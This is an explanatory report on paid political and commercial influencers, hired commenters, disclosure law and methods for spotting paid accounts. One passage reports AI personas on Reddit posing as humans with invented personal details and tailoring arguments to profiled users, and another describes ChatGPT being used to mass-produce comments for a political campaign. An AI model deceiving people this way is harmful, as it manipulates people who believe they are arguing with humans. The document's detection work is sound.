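The Times found most of its cases by searching campaign finance reports for payments to influencers, then looking at what those people had posted. California was a good place to try this because the state requires campaigns to report payments that their contractors pass on to others.

Two unsuccessful Democratic candidates for governor spent heavily on influencers. Tom Steyer's campaign paid 17 influencers at least $5,000 each, including $400,000 to Carlos Eduardo Espina, who has more than 14 million followers on TikTok. Katie Porter's campaign paid 12 influencers a total of $139,500, including $25,000 to Avery Cyrus, a lifestyle creator, for what appeared to be a single post. The post disappeared after the Times asked about it.

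California law requires people to disclose that a political post is paid. The Times found three TikTok posts for Porter with no disclosure. Seven more had one that viewers could see only by opening a hidden section for comments that TikTok had flagged as possibly offensive. Sander Jennings, who received $22,000, said that he and the campaign had agreed to put the disclosure in the comments because TikTok bans paid political content and they wanted to keep the post from being removed. He said he did not know why the disclosure had ended up in the hidden section. Porter said that everything that went out had been reviewed and complied with the law.

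So an honest label on the video would have met the state's requirements but also led to the video's deletion. A missing label on TikTok is therefore weak evidence of an intention to deceive, though this does not excuse the three posts with no disclosure anywhere.

Steyer's payments also show that several firms can stand between the client and the person posting. His campaign hired Group Project, a digital strategy firm, which hired Gutsy Media. Gutsy Media then paid UnderCurrent, the agency that represents the left-wing commentator Josh Greene. Greene received $21,500. He disclosed payment on three posts about Steyer and told the Times that the campaign had ordered only those three. He said that he had praised Steyer in other posts without being paid, and that he takes money only from candidates he would support anyway.

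That may well be true, and it shows a weakness in judging post by post. Under the three tests, a post that nobody ordered counts as Greene's own opinion, even if its subject pays him for another the following week. A follower would presumably want to know about the money when reading either post.

Other campaigns bought posts in bulk. Companies known as user-generated content platforms pay little-known creators small sums to publish hundreds of nearly identical videos, in the hope that a few will spread. The Times found at least 87 people registered with one such company, SideShift, who had posted in support of Steyer or of Haley Stevens, a Senate candidate in Michigan, or had joined a campaign to circulate clips of James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. Most of their posts did not mention payment. SideShift said it tells creators to follow the disclosure rules that apply to them, and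 called for clearer rules.

One of the 87 had made dozens of videos for Steyer. Weeks later she complained on a different account about prices "here in Michigan", and then talked about Wisconsin on a third. According to corporate records, she lives in Missouri. Steyer's campaign paid her $1,320, or at most $55 each for two dozen or more videos. Her face was real, and presumably some of her opinions about prices were too. She was found out because she appeared as a local in more than one state, which nobody watching a single account could have noticed.

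Republicans buy posts too. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions a paid campaign on X that benefited Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton while he faced impeachment. It also mentions a complaint by Representative Barry Moore of Alabama that at least eight accounts had taken money to attack his military record.

### Polymarket's payment records

Polymarket runs a prediction market, a site where people bet on events such as elections. In June 2026 a source showed reporters PayPal records, and the reporters compared the payments with what the recipients had posted on X. Politico's *‘Unbelievable how accurate’* (2026) reported that the influencers posted about Polymarket at least 490 times over the 14 months covered by the records without clearly disclosing a paid partnership. They included the conservative Alex LoRusso and the progressive Brian Krassenstein, so a reader who compared what the two political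 sides said about the odds would have found paid people on both. Polymarket told Politico that such partnerships were part of its standard business practices.

The money came from the personal PayPal account of the company's marketing chief, Matthew Modabber. The Block's *Polymarket paid creators to stage fake winning bets on dummy sites* (2026) reports that at least $350,000 went to creators or influencers, and that the account paid out more than $2.5 million to over 800 people altogether. The larger figure can't be treated as the cost of the campaign, because it doesn't show what the other payments were for. The 490 posts also don't necessarily correspond to 490 purchases. The records do establish that a person who took money from Modabber also promoted the company, a link that the posts alone would not reveal.

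A second investigation, by The Wall Street Journal, reviewed 1,105 videos from ten creators, most of them college-aged. About 70% of the videos showed a bet. These bets totaled about $1.9 million, and all of them were fake, filmed on copies of Polymarket's website. In 118 videos, the creators celebrated winning nearly $900,000 on bets that would actually have lost more than $166,000. They earned about $2,000 to $3,000 a month and were instructed not to disclose the arrangement.

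The training was as organised as InfoLeader's. *Internal videos show how Polymarket trained creators on fake bets* (Angelo, 2026) describes a one-minute tutorial in which a marketing employee explains how to make a deposit on the imitation site and says, "This is fake money." One creator reported a rate of $10 per 1,000 views, which rewards posts that spread widely, unlike InfoLeader's quota, which rewarded steady output. Some creators also received a list of words to avoid, including "betting" and "gambling".

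After the reports appeared, Polymarket announced an audit of its promotional content. Senators from both parties asked the regulator of US derivatives markets to investigate. The Block reported that the National Association of Consumer Advocates sued the company for misleading college students.

By autumn Polymarket was paying for labelled posts on a large scale. For *Inside Polymarket's Paid Quote-Retweet Esports Program*, Klimentov (2026) viewed the Discord server where the company runs a scheme for fans of competitive video gaming. More than 800 participants, including commentators, players, coaches and employees of tournament organisers, could earn from $10 to several hundred dollars each time they shared a Polymarket post with their own comment. A company representative told participants that "this needs to look organic", although the company's guidelines required disclosure and the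 posts carried X's "Paid partnership" tag.

These posts count as advertising when they carry the tag. Readers can see from the tag that a post is paid, but not that hundreds of people are on the same scheme. A fan who sees a coach, a commentator and a former player all mention the odds in one evening, each with a small grey tag, may still conclude that everyone in the sport follows Polymarket.

### What sellers of products must disclose

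In the United States, the rules depend on what the post promotes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, has long treated hidden payments for endorsing products or services as deceptive. Endorsers must disclose any connection to the seller that would affect how people judge the endorsement, and must do so where people will notice it.

The FTC's Consumer Review Rule, in force since October 2024, also forbids businesses to write, buy or sell reviews and testimonials attributed to people who do not exist or who never used the product, including reviews written by a language model. Businesses may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and managers may not review their own company's products without disclosing their role. The rule also bans buying or selling fake followers and views for commercial purposes when the buyer or seller knows,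 or should know, that they are fake.

Under the rule, a court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, the maximum set in 2025. If each fake review counts as a violation, twenty could cost a company more than $1 million. The FTC usually cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first offence involving an ordinary undisclosed endorsement, so inventing a customer is much riskier than secretly paying a real one.

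The rule defines a consumer review as something published on a site, or a section of a site, meant for reviews, and a Reddit thread is not obviously such a place. Its definition of a testimonial is wider and covers any promotional message that people are likely to take for a customer's experience. A comment by an invented patient who credits a peptide with healing their knee would seem to fit, and a video of a winning bet that never took place arguably would too.

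Enforcement began cautiously in December 2025, when the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of the rule. Such a letter is not a finding that the company broke the law, but a company that ignores it will struggle to claim later that it didn't know the rule. A 2026 case against TruHeight, which sells supplements marketed as helping children grow taller, concerned, among other things, fake profiles that posted praise for the products. The rule covers invented customers more plainly than any other conduct.

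### The gap for political posts

The FTC's disclosure rule exempts political messages, so it does not help voters. The Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign spending, has received several proposals for rules on paid social media posts but has never acted on them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, just four states require influencers to disclose paid political messages, and their rules apply only to state and local races. A creator in California therefore had to disclose payment for a video about the governor's race, but would not have had to do so for a video about a US Senate race.

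Federal spending reports fill little of this gap. Campaigns for federal office do not have to report what their contractors pay to others, so for a chain of payments like the one between Steyer and Greene, the reports would show only the first payment. Even a direct payment can be described in a way that obscures its purpose. Chuck Park, a congressional candidate in New York, listed a $300 payment to Greene as "staff salary", although he said Greene had not worked for the campaign.

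Representative Mark Takano of California introduced a bill in June 2026 that would require anyone paid by a candidate or political committee to say so clearly. He concedes that campaigns could still hide payments behind layers of contractors. The bill might also not cover Build American AI's videos, because they sell no product and need not mention a candidate, and the client is a nonprofit.

The European Union's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, covers paid messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or the making of laws. A paid video meant to change opinion on AI legislation could therefore qualify even if it names no politician. Each advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor, along with a notice of details such as the amount spent. The exemption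 for opinions that people express in a personal capacity does not cover posts that influencers are paid to make. Sponsors from outside the EU may not pay for political advertising about a vote in the three months before it. Fines can reach 6% of a sponsor's or service provider's annual income or turnover.

Under rules like these, Boyle's offer would have been clearly unlawful, because the agency promised in writing to leave out both the label and the sponsor's name. The rules would be less effective against a client who pays in cryptocurrency from Moscow and already expects to break the law. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements in the EU when the regulation took effect, saying that its requirements were unworkable. That removed a large part of the labelled advertising, but an agency can still pay a creator directly, without the platform handling the money.

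## How hired people differ from bots

A client who orders comments may get them from a person, a program or both, and often cannot tell which. The difference matters to an investigator because a tool built to find software will miss a hired person. The table compares a hired person with the type of bot that was usual before language models. Those bots reposted a fixed text or filled in a template.

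| Feature | Simple bot | Hired person | Have language models erased the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Can post hundreds of times a day | Has limited time, but may run many accounts | No, volume depends on how the operator sets the program |
| Hours | Any hour, or a fixed schedule | Stops to sleep, and often for evenings and weekends | No, though an operator can make a bot keep office hours |
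| Wording | Repeats itself | Varies with effort, otherwise pastes | Mostly |
| Replies to challenges | None, or beside the point | Can answer, but may have no reason to | Mostly |
| Past life of the account | Short, empty or bought | Genuine on an own account, invented on an alias account | No, a model can write posts but cannot age them |
| Device and network | Often a server running many accounts | A personal phone, or an office computer shared by several accounts | No |
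| Cost per comment | Under one cent | About $2 in Moldova, far more for influencers | Partly, because good text now costs almost nothing |

Fluent, relevant replies are no longer a good sign that a commenter is a person. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI personas on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. According to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), the personas posted 1,783 comments over about four months and won 137 deltas. Their comments included invented personal details, such as a job at a domestic violence shelter. Some personas tailored their replies to a second model's guesses about the other person's age, gender and politics. The people they argued with reportedly didn't notice that they were AI, and the forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after the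 researchers had collected their data.

A good answer to a challenge is weak evidence of a human, and silence is weak evidence of a bot. A commenter paid a fixed sum per approved post gains nothing by staying to argue, so a hired person may also not reply.

An account's past is harder to fake than its writing. A model can write five years of posts about a dog in a few minutes, but the posts will all have current dates and no old replies from friends who had met the dog. Sellers therefore charge more for older accounts. On 2 November 2026, Novaknown found new Reddit accounts on sale for about 9 cents and accounts registered in 2022 for about 56 cents.

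Novaknown also found custom comments from aged accounts selling for 20 cents each. That is far more than a bot comment costs, but only a tenth of InfoLeader's top rate. It leaves little to pay a writer, so the customer or a language model probably writes the comments.

Most device and network traces are visible only to the platform. In 2021, notifications in a Reddit app accidentally exposed entries from the site's spam filter (lyra, 2026, *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals*). An entry recorded the account's age, score and number of reports against it, along with the internet provider, browser and language settings. Irena, the school secretary, would comment from the phone and home connection she has used for years. Daniel's eight characters at the agency may share a browser and an office network, which could reveal to the platform, but not to readers, that one person runs them.

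### South Korea's intelligence service

Some of the best evidence of how hired people behave comes from South Korea's 2012 presidential election. Agents of the National Intelligence Service (NIS) posed as ordinary citizens on Twitter and promoted the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye. On 11 December, less than ten days before the vote, an opposition congressman found one of the agents in an office the NIS used for the campaign. She locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted over 180 files from her computers, but prosecutors still recovered emails with lists of accounts, passwords and instructions.

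In *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019) searched a 10% sample of Twitter posts from June to December 2012 for the accounts listed in the court records. They found 702 of them, with about 195,000 tweets. The list came mainly from the agents' emails, so the researchers did not have to infer from an account's behavior whether it belonged to the campaign.

They explain the behaviour with principal-agent theory, which economists use when one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) but cannot fully observe the agent's work. Here the NIS leadership was the principal, and the staff who posted were the agents.

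1. The principal wants to change opinions, and for that the posts have to look like the work of many independent citizens.
2. The people who post mainly want their pay, so they have little reason to do more than the job requires.
3. The principal can easily count posts and accounts, but has to read them closely to judge whether they are original and believable.
4. The staff therefore deliver the number at the least effort, by running many similar accounts and pasting the same text into them.
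5. The principal can supervise the staff directly or make them work fixed hours, but then the accounts go quiet when the working day ends.

Hiding a campaign better also has drawbacks. Spreading messages out means fewer of them in any given period, rewording them takes work, and posts on unrelated subjects may drown out the campaign's message.

The court records closely match this account. The agents met every day to receive their tasks, then went to internet cafés to hide their network addresses. They regularly reported the number of tweets they had sent, followers they had gained and tweets by right-wing opinion leaders they had retweeted. Their supervisors do not seem to have rewarded them for creating believable characters.

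The campaign's accounts tweeted mostly during office hours and much less at weekends, while other Korean users were most active after work and at weekends. After the campaign was discovered on 11 December, its activity fell abruptly, just as the approaching election made ordinary users more active.

The agents also copied heavily. Of roughly 100,000 tweets that were not retweets, about 45,000 appeared on more than one NIS account. More than 85% of the matching tweets came within a minute of each other, and over half came in the same second. Many of the agents were using TweetDeck, which lets one person post from several accounts at once, so their timing looked like a bot's. Others apparently pasted the text by hand.

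Most of this copying took place among accounts run by the same agent. Some agents retweeted colleagues, but the duplicated tweets fell into clusters that largely matched the list of who ran which account. Ten accounts that post the same text may therefore belong to one employee rather than ten.

A search for bots would have missed most of the campaign. Many researchers at the time treated any account with more than 50 tweets a day as highly automated. When Keller and colleagues applied this rule, it caught only 94 of the 702 known accounts, roughly the group that posted little except newspaper headlines. The known accounts averaged about 13 tweets a day, if the 10% sample is representative. The rule also caught 511 of another 834 accounts that the researchers suspected because of their links to the known ones. But it flagged 14,522 other accounts as well, which may well have been bots but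 probably had nothing to do with the NIS.

The same lack of effort may explain why the campaign had little success on Twitter. Other users mentioned a known NIS account 6.7 times on average during the period, compared with 25.2 times for an ordinary account. NIS accounts received more retweets than ordinary ones, but about 40% of those retweets came from within the campaign. Keller and colleagues could not measure whether the tweets changed any votes.

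### The same habits in other countries

To see whether these habits were typical beyond a single case, Schoch and colleagues also applied the method to campaigns that Twitter had exposed in many countries by February 2021. In the 33 campaigns with at least 50,000 tweets, an average of 74% of the accounts had posted or retweeted the same message within one minute of another account in the campaign.

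Activity also followed the working week. It dropped on Saturday and Sunday in campaigns from countries with a Christian background, and on Friday in campaigns associated with Muslim-majority countries such as Iran and the United Arab Emirates.

Genuine campaigners also share slogans, so the researchers looked at a German COVID-19 vaccination campaign in which influencers and other users posted personal messages under the hashtag #allesindenArm ("everything into the arm"). Participants copied one another about as little as a random sample of users, and they posted at the same times of day as everyone else. The Indian hashtag volunteers would probably have stood out from ordinary users on these measures, so copying is evidence of central organisation rather than of payment.

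Twitter may have found the campaigns by looking for copying, in which case the 74% would partly reflect its method. The South Korean list does not have this problem. The test also missed about a quarter of the accounts, even though they belonged to campaigns that Twitter had already caught.

The principal-agent argument also depends on what the client rewards. It fits the Moldovan quotas better than paying by views, as at Polymarket, because paying by views gives people a reason to make videos worth watching. An influencer with a large audience also has a reputation to protect. Clients who pay for results may therefore get commenters who are harder to recognise, but they pay more.

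### When staff use a language model

Staff who once pasted the same sentence everywhere can now ask an AI model for a hundred versions of it. For example, OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* reported in June 2025 that the company had banned ChatGPT accounts connected to Comm&Sense Inc., a marketing firm in the Philippines. The firm had not responded to a request for comment, according to the Inquirer's *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov’t drive*.

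The users first had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about political events and suggest themes for replies. They then asked it for many comments on each theme, usually of ten words or fewer, in English or Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. Most of the comments praised President Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte. Some called Duterte "Princess Fiona", possibly after the character in *Shrek*.

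Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments on five channels that had all published the same videos with different captions. On Facebook, the comments appeared under reports by mainstream news outlets. OpenAI does not say whether employees or a program posted the comments, so it is unclear whether the accounts were alias accounts or bots.

The clearest evidence came from the users' own requests. They had ChatGPT write sales pitches stating that the campaign had created five TikTok channels to promote Marcos's agenda. They also requested ordinary commercial marketing, which suggested a public relations firm with several clients. OpenAI could also see which comments its model had written and find them online. An outsider could see only the repeated videos and many short, cheerful comments full of emojis, and a ten-word comment offers little text to analyse.

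The campaign posted at least thousands of comments, but most of those OpenAI found had no likes, replies or shares, and none had ten or more. As in South Korea, the operators produced many posts that few people engaged with. OpenAI believes the operators tried several times to return after the bans.

Rewording messages seems to hide a campaign from some detectors but not others. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels about the wars in the Middle East and inserted campaigns written by a language model. Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, staggered them or left out links. Software that compares meanings, even across languages, found campaigns that posted a lot but missed those that posted little. It also wrongly flagged some political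 perspectives more often than others.

The inserted campaigns had no staff who might do the work carelessly. In a real agency, somebody still has to ask the model for variety, check the comments and post them at different times. A model makes it easy to vary the wording, but it does not change the staff's working hours, the topics in their brief or the date their contract ends.

### Checking that a person is there

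Platforms can also try to check that a human is behind an account. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced such checks on 25 March (Reddit, 2026). The site labels permitted automated accounts "[App]" and may ask other accounts to prove that a human is behind them, but only if they behave suspiciously, for example by posting unusually fast. Reddit expects such requests to be rare and can restrict accounts that fail.

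Huffman described three kinds of proof:

- A passkey is a login credential that a user typically unlocks on their own device with a fingerprint, face or PIN. In Huffman's words, it shows only that "a human probably did something".
- A biometric service such as World ID can show that the account holder is a distinct individual without giving Reddit a name.
- A government ID check, which Reddit likes least, is for countries whose laws require one, such as the United Kingdom and Australia.

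A bot that runs unattended fails the passkey check, although its operator can unlock the device for it. Daniel passes it eight times, once for each of his characters. Proof of individuality could stop him if Reddit allowed each person only one account, but Huffman announces no such limit in his post. A person who has bought an aged account can also pass the check.

Irena would pass all three checks because she is a real person using her own account, and none of them tests whether someone pays her. She would probably never have to take one, since a few comments a week from a familiar phone give Reddit no reason to suspect automation. An employee who pastes comments from ChatGPT can also pass, because Reddit has no sitewide ban on AI-written text, though individual communities can make their own rules.

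Reddit's bot checks can also affect genuine users. PPC Land (2026) reports that users feared losing their accounts if Reddit mistook them for bots. Because Reddit also considers user reports, hostile users might try to trigger checks on people with unpopular views.

### What Reddit's spam figures count

Reddit removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day. In July 2026 it also said that its improved automated systems caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter. If both figures are right, many of the removed accounts probably never posted anything users could see.

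Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) reports that the systems blocked 23 million spam views and revoked nearly two million inauthentic votes a day. PPC Land explains that the blocked views are ones users would otherwise have had, so the figure is not a count of separate posts.

Reddit also said that users were seeing 20% less spam, but reports differ on the baseline period. Engadget compares the first quarter with the previous three months, while The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) compares it with the same quarter a year earlier. Reddit can measure only the spam it recognises, so all these figures leave out paid comments that its systems fail to detect.

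Volunteer moderators still do much of the work of removing content. Reddit's transparency report for July to December 2025 lists 154 million posts and comments that moderators or staff removed or users deleted. Moderators removed more than 81 million of these, about two-thirds of them with automated tools. Not all were spam, since moderators also remove posts that are off topic or badly formatted.

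Spam filters and moderators judge what an account does, so they can catch hired people who would pass a check that they are human. One marketing agency posts on Reddit to get its clients mentioned in chatbots' answers. Its founder told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Star, that ChatGPT had cited some posts within a day. Reddit had since removed some of those posts, and she responded by continuing to publish new ones.

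A 2018 case gives a rough idea of how many paid accounts such moderation can catch. Reddit banned 944 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, which paid staff to pose as Americans. According to Novaknown, 282 of them had earned any karma, the points users receive when others vote for their posts. Routine moderation had already removed 145 of the 282 before Reddit began its investigation. Those accounts existed to serve a campaign, so a filter had much more evidence to use than it would have from a few paid comments among years of ordinary ones.

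## What to look for in one account's comment history

Someone who reads an account's whole history can compare the suspicious comments with what it posted before they began. The work has four steps:

1. Save the history before it changes.
2. Split it into periods.
3. Measure the same things in each period.
4. Take the same measurements from similar accounts.

### Saving, splitting and comparing

A useful copy of the comment history records when the investigator made it and, for each comment, the full text, date and time, thread, and whether it was a reply to someone. Speed matters because most people who delete a Reddit post do so within a day or a week, as Reagle found in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* (2023).

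HouseFresh's *How to spot fake Reddit posts about products* warns that spammers edit old posts that rank highly in Google to add affiliate links, which earn them a commission on sales. The edit thanks everyone for their advice and names the product the author supposedly bought. Many honest people also edit their posts to say what they bought, and only an earlier copy can show what a post said before.

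Public archives are little help on Reddit. Willison (2025) quotes a report that Reddit would block the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, from everything except Reddit's home page. *Reddit Is Going Logged-In Only* (Csutoras, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Reddit was also testing whether to make people log in to read the site.

The periods can be months, or blocks of, say, 50 comments. Blocks are better for someone who posts irregularly, because an investigator can learn almost nothing from a month with two comments. If an event prompted the suspicion, such as the announcement of a shopping centre, its date is a natural dividing line. An investigator who tries several dates and keeps the one with the most dramatic result will make any account look suspicious, unless they do the same for the comparison group.

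The comparison group should consist of accounts that wrote about as much as the one being examined, in the same communities and during the same months. A third of Irena's recent comments might concern the shopping centre, but that is not a lot if her unpaid neighbours wrote about little else that spring.

Each of the seven signals below is common enough in innocent accounts that finding one means little. If each appeared in 5% of innocent accounts, independently of the others, about 30% of innocent accounts would show at least one.

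### A sudden change of topic

The topics of an account's comments may change abruptly because a new owner has bought the account, or because the old owner has started receiving a brief. An investigator can measure the change by sorting the comments in each period by topic and comparing the counts.

Suppose an account wrote 60 comments about football, 40 about films and none about mining in one period. In the next it wrote 10 about football, 10 about films and 80 in defence of a mining company. Cosine distance turns the difference between (60, 40, 0) and (10, 10, 80) into a single number:

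1. Multiply the matching counts and add the results: 60 × 10 + 40 × 10 + 0 × 80 = 1,000.
2. For each period, square the counts, add them and take the square root. This gives about 72.1 and 81.2.
3. Divide the first result by the product of the other two: 1,000 ÷ (72.1 × 81.2) ≈ 0.17.
4. Subtract from 1, which gives a distance of about 0.83.

A distance of 0 means the topics kept the same proportions, and 1 means the two periods had no topic in common. An account that went from (60, 40, 0) to (50, 45, 5) would score only about 0.01. The measure doesn't depend on volume, so the account would get the same score if it also started posting ten times as much.

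A new father who stops writing about football and films and starts writing about his baby's sleep would also score 0.83. Illness, a new job, an election or a war can change a person's subject just as fast. It therefore helps to check what stayed the same. A new parent usually keeps the same spelling and bedtime and some of the same acquaintances, but all of these may change at once when an account is sold. If the owner has only taken on paid work, these habits and acquaintances may not change at all.

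### The behaviour-change method

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, March 2026) describes an automated way to compare an account with its own past. The method compares the kinds of action the account takes and the kinds of material it posts, but not the topics.

1. The program writes the account's history as a string of symbols, using a notation called BLOC (Behavioral Languages for Online Characterization). T stands for a new post, r for a repost, p for a reply and a dot for a pause. An account that replied, posted and then reposted, with pauses in between, becomes "p.T.r". A second string records what each post contained, such as text, a link, a hashtag or a picture.
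2. It cuts the strings into segments. The researchers tried cutting at every pause longer than a set time such as an hour, at the end of each week and after every four actions.
3. It compares each segment either with the one before or with everything before it, using cosine or compression distance.
4. It sorts the distances into ten ranges between 0 and 1, once for actions and once for content. The resulting 20 numbers are the account's features.
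5. It looks for the accounts with the most similar features among those whose type the researchers already know, and gives the new account the same label.

Compression distance uses the fact that repetitive data can be stored in less space. The program compresses two segments separately and then together. It subtracts the smaller separate size from the joint size and divides by the larger separate size. If each segment takes 100 bytes alone and the two take 110 together, the second adds almost nothing new, and the distance is 0.10. If they take 190 together, the distance is 0.90. Unlike cosine distance, this measure depends on the order of the actions.

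People were moderately consistent, with distances clustered between 0.1 and 0.3 in most of the human datasets. Some groups of bots changed much less, and others changed much more, perhaps because their operators had given them a new purpose.

Ariyarathne and colleagues report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to the type in question and the share of all accounts of that type that the method finds. A perfect score is 1. On 32,056 bots and 42,773 human accounts, the method scored 0.86. Botometer, an established detector that uses more than 1,000 features, scored 0.92 on the same data.

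The method did better at recognising members of 32 influence campaigns, with an average of 0.88. Its scores ranged from 0.71 for a campaign linked to Qatar to 1.00 for one of the Chinese and one of the Venezuelan campaigns. The best of three older methods, which looks for accounts that are active at the same times, averaged 0.76.

These scores come from favourable conditions. The researchers tested one account at a time against the other accounts in its dataset, so the program could compare it with confirmed members of the same campaign, which an investigator with a single suspicious account can't do. Half the accounts in each test belonged to the campaign, a far larger share than on any normal forum, and the researchers reported the scores from the best of several settings.

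All the data also date from before Twitter became X in 2023, but they include one network of 1,140 bots that wrote with ChatGPT. The method scored 0.94 on that network, while two of the older methods scored 0.99.

Ariyarathne and colleagues warn that detection is harder when a campaign employs real people, but they give no separate score for such campaigns. Irena would be hard to detect because she replied to neighbours before the agency hired her and still does, so her string of symbols hardly changes. Her brief changes the topic of her comments, which the notation doesn't record and the researchers leave to future work. The 0.83 in the football example measures this change of topic, so it can't be compared with the distances in their study, where 0.83 would mean a drastic change in the mix of posts, replies and links.

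### One brand or cause in most comments

A client pays for mentions of one name, so a paid account may mention that name repeatedly. Two useful measures are the share of the account's comments that mention any brand and the share of those that mention the same brand. For a political account, the equivalent is the share of comments that support or attack one candidate or policy. Enthusiasts also do this without being paid, as do employees who post in their free time and people whose hobby revolves around one manufacturer.

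In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?* (September 2026), Vijeh studied who recommends brands on six Reddit forums about knives. Vijeh runs a website for knife collectors and collects the forums' posts for it, using software that picks out brand names. The study covers 51,129 comments on 6,675 posts. It focuses on "buying threads", where somebody asks what to buy, because those are the threads where a planted comment is worth paying for.

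Vijeh took the 987 accounts with at least ten comments and scored each by how often it named a brand, with extra weight for always naming the same one. The top 5%, which Vijeh called "brand-loyal", were 49 accounts that wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions in buying threads.

That share means little unless we know how much the 49 accounts post in general. Vijeh built a null model, a calculation of what the data would look like if it made no difference who wrote in which thread. The model kept every brand mention in place and randomly reassigned the authors' names, so that prolific authors still received many mentions and quiet ones few. After 1,000 rounds, the expected share was 7.9%. The gap between 7.9% and 11.3% is about 50 of the 1,471 mentions in the buying threads, or roughly one for each brand-loyal account.

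The gap was much wider for one brand, where the brand-loyal accounts wrote 31% of its mentions in buying threads, against 8% expected by chance. Anyone who checks many brands will find one that stands out by luck, so a figure for a single brand needs stronger evidence than the overall one. Still, 31% is high enough to justify reading those accounts' comment histories.

Vijeh checked the comment histories of accounts loyal to knife brands and found nothing unusual. If a paid campaign were using cheap accounts, they should be new and show few interests beyond knives. These accounts' histories went back about 4.5 years and covered 66 forums, the same as in a comparison group.

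The study therefore shows that a few accounts make more than their share of the recommendations, but not that anybody pays them. Someone who loves one knife maker and enjoys giving advice would comment in buying threads just as often. The accounts' ordinary histories don't rule out payment either. They make it unlikely that the accounts were newly registered in a batch, but a personal account like Irena's has a long and varied history by definition, and sellers advertise aged accounts that they have prepared for weeks before the first brand mention. Other people can recompute the figures for buying threads from Vijeh's published data, but they can't check the histories because Vijeh withheld the usernames to protect people who may have done nothing wrong.

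Vijeh nearly missed the result because the software saved each thread soon after it opened, when most of the recommendations had yet to arrive. In that first collection of about 800 mentions, the brand-loyal accounts had 7.6% against an expected 7.1%, which is no real difference. Vijeh then went back to 3,607 posts that were more than two days old, and the number of comments rose from 21,673 to 51,129. An investigator needs to save a new thread immediately, before anyone deletes anything, and again a few days later.

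### Dormant accounts and office hours

Some accounts post nothing for years and then start giving opinions about a particular company, such as a mining company. People usually suspect that someone has sold the login. Moderators quoted in PPC Land's *Reddit profile privacy feature enables bot farms to conceal spam operations* look for this pattern when they check profiles. A paid commenter may also go quiet because no client is paying.

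The things to note are the longest gap between two comments, what the account wrote before and after it, and the share of days on which it posted. A long gap can be innocent, since people leave a site because they have exams or a small child, and many come back for an election. An account that returns to its old subjects after two years is much less suspicious than one that returns to write only about a single new subject.

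People who post as a job keep regular hours. The simplest count is the share of comments written from Monday to Friday between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Those 45 hours are 27% of the week, but someone who posts evenly through a 16-hour waking day would write 40% of their comments in them. A share of 50% is therefore only 10 points above what even posting would produce, and many people who comment while bored at a desk job will exceed it. The count also depends on knowing the time zone. If an investigator tries several zones until the comments fit office hours, the fit is not evidence of paid posting.

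The best evidence on both signals comes from Bulgaria. During the 2013 and 2014 protests against Plamen Oresharski's government, the news site Bivol published leaked documents alleging that the ruling Socialist party was paying for comments. One contract was for 250 comments a month from invented users with varied profiles and changing network addresses.

Mihaylov, Koychev and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Paid Opinion Manipulation Trolls*, searched the forum of the newspaper Dnevnik for the accounts named in the leak. They had collected 1.9 million comments by 14,598 users from January 2013 to April 2015. The leak identified only 15 paid users, too few to train a detection program, so they trained it on 314 people whom at least five other users had called trolls and 314 active users whom nobody had called trolls. The program's inputs included the votes an account's comments received, how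 often the account replied, how early it joined a thread and when it posted.

The paid users had commented on only 15% of the days since they joined, compared with 36% for ordinary users and 52% for those accused of being trolls. On the days they commented, they wrote about twice as much as ordinary users. They commented mostly on working days, during working hours. Mihaylov and colleagues suggest that the paid users wrote only when paid to.

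The researchers tested the program on only eight users, four ordinary ones and the only four paid ones who had written 100 comments or more. It identified three of the four paid users and wrongly flagged nobody. The day of the week alone identified all four but also wrongly flagged one ordinary user. Both methods therefore classified seven of the eight users correctly. Coin tosses would do at least that well about once in 28 attempts, and the researchers tried more than 30 combinations of features, so the result is a hint at most.

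It also needed long histories, because the program missed most paid users with fewer than 40 comments.

Mihaylov and colleagues themselves compare their use of accusations to a witch hunt, and their figures give some reason for concern. The accused were more likely than ordinary users to reply to others, while the paid users tended to post their comment and stay out of personal quarrels. So accusations may pick out people who argue a lot, as apparently happened when Chinese users accused one another of belonging to the 50 Cent Party.

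*Hunting for Troll Comments in News Community Forums* (2019), by Mihaylov and Nakov, studies single comments rather than accounts. The leaked documents contained 10,150 paid comments, 650 of them from Dnevnik's forum. Mihaylov and Nakov paired each of the 650 with a comment from the same thread by a user whom nobody had accused. These labels are much better than accusations because the documents show which comments were paid for. The researchers' program distinguished the paid comments from the others with 81 to 82% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

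Timing was less useful here. Mihaylov and Nakov conclude that paid commenters were clever enough to post at the same times as everyone else, which seems to contradict the earlier study. The way the comments were chosen may explain the conflict. Two comments in one thread respond to the same news story and often appear within hours of each other, so pairing them removes much of any difference in timing. It is still reasonable to count how many comments in a whole history were posted during office hours, but the timing of a single comment is weak evidence.

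### Stock phrases and unanswered questions

In the Bulgarian study, a program that used only the words of the comments was about 76% accurate. Mihaylov and Nakov explain that paid commenters had to defend set points, which narrowed their vocabulary, while other users could write what they liked. The researchers trained and tested the program on the same campaign, so it would probably need retraining for another client's talking points.

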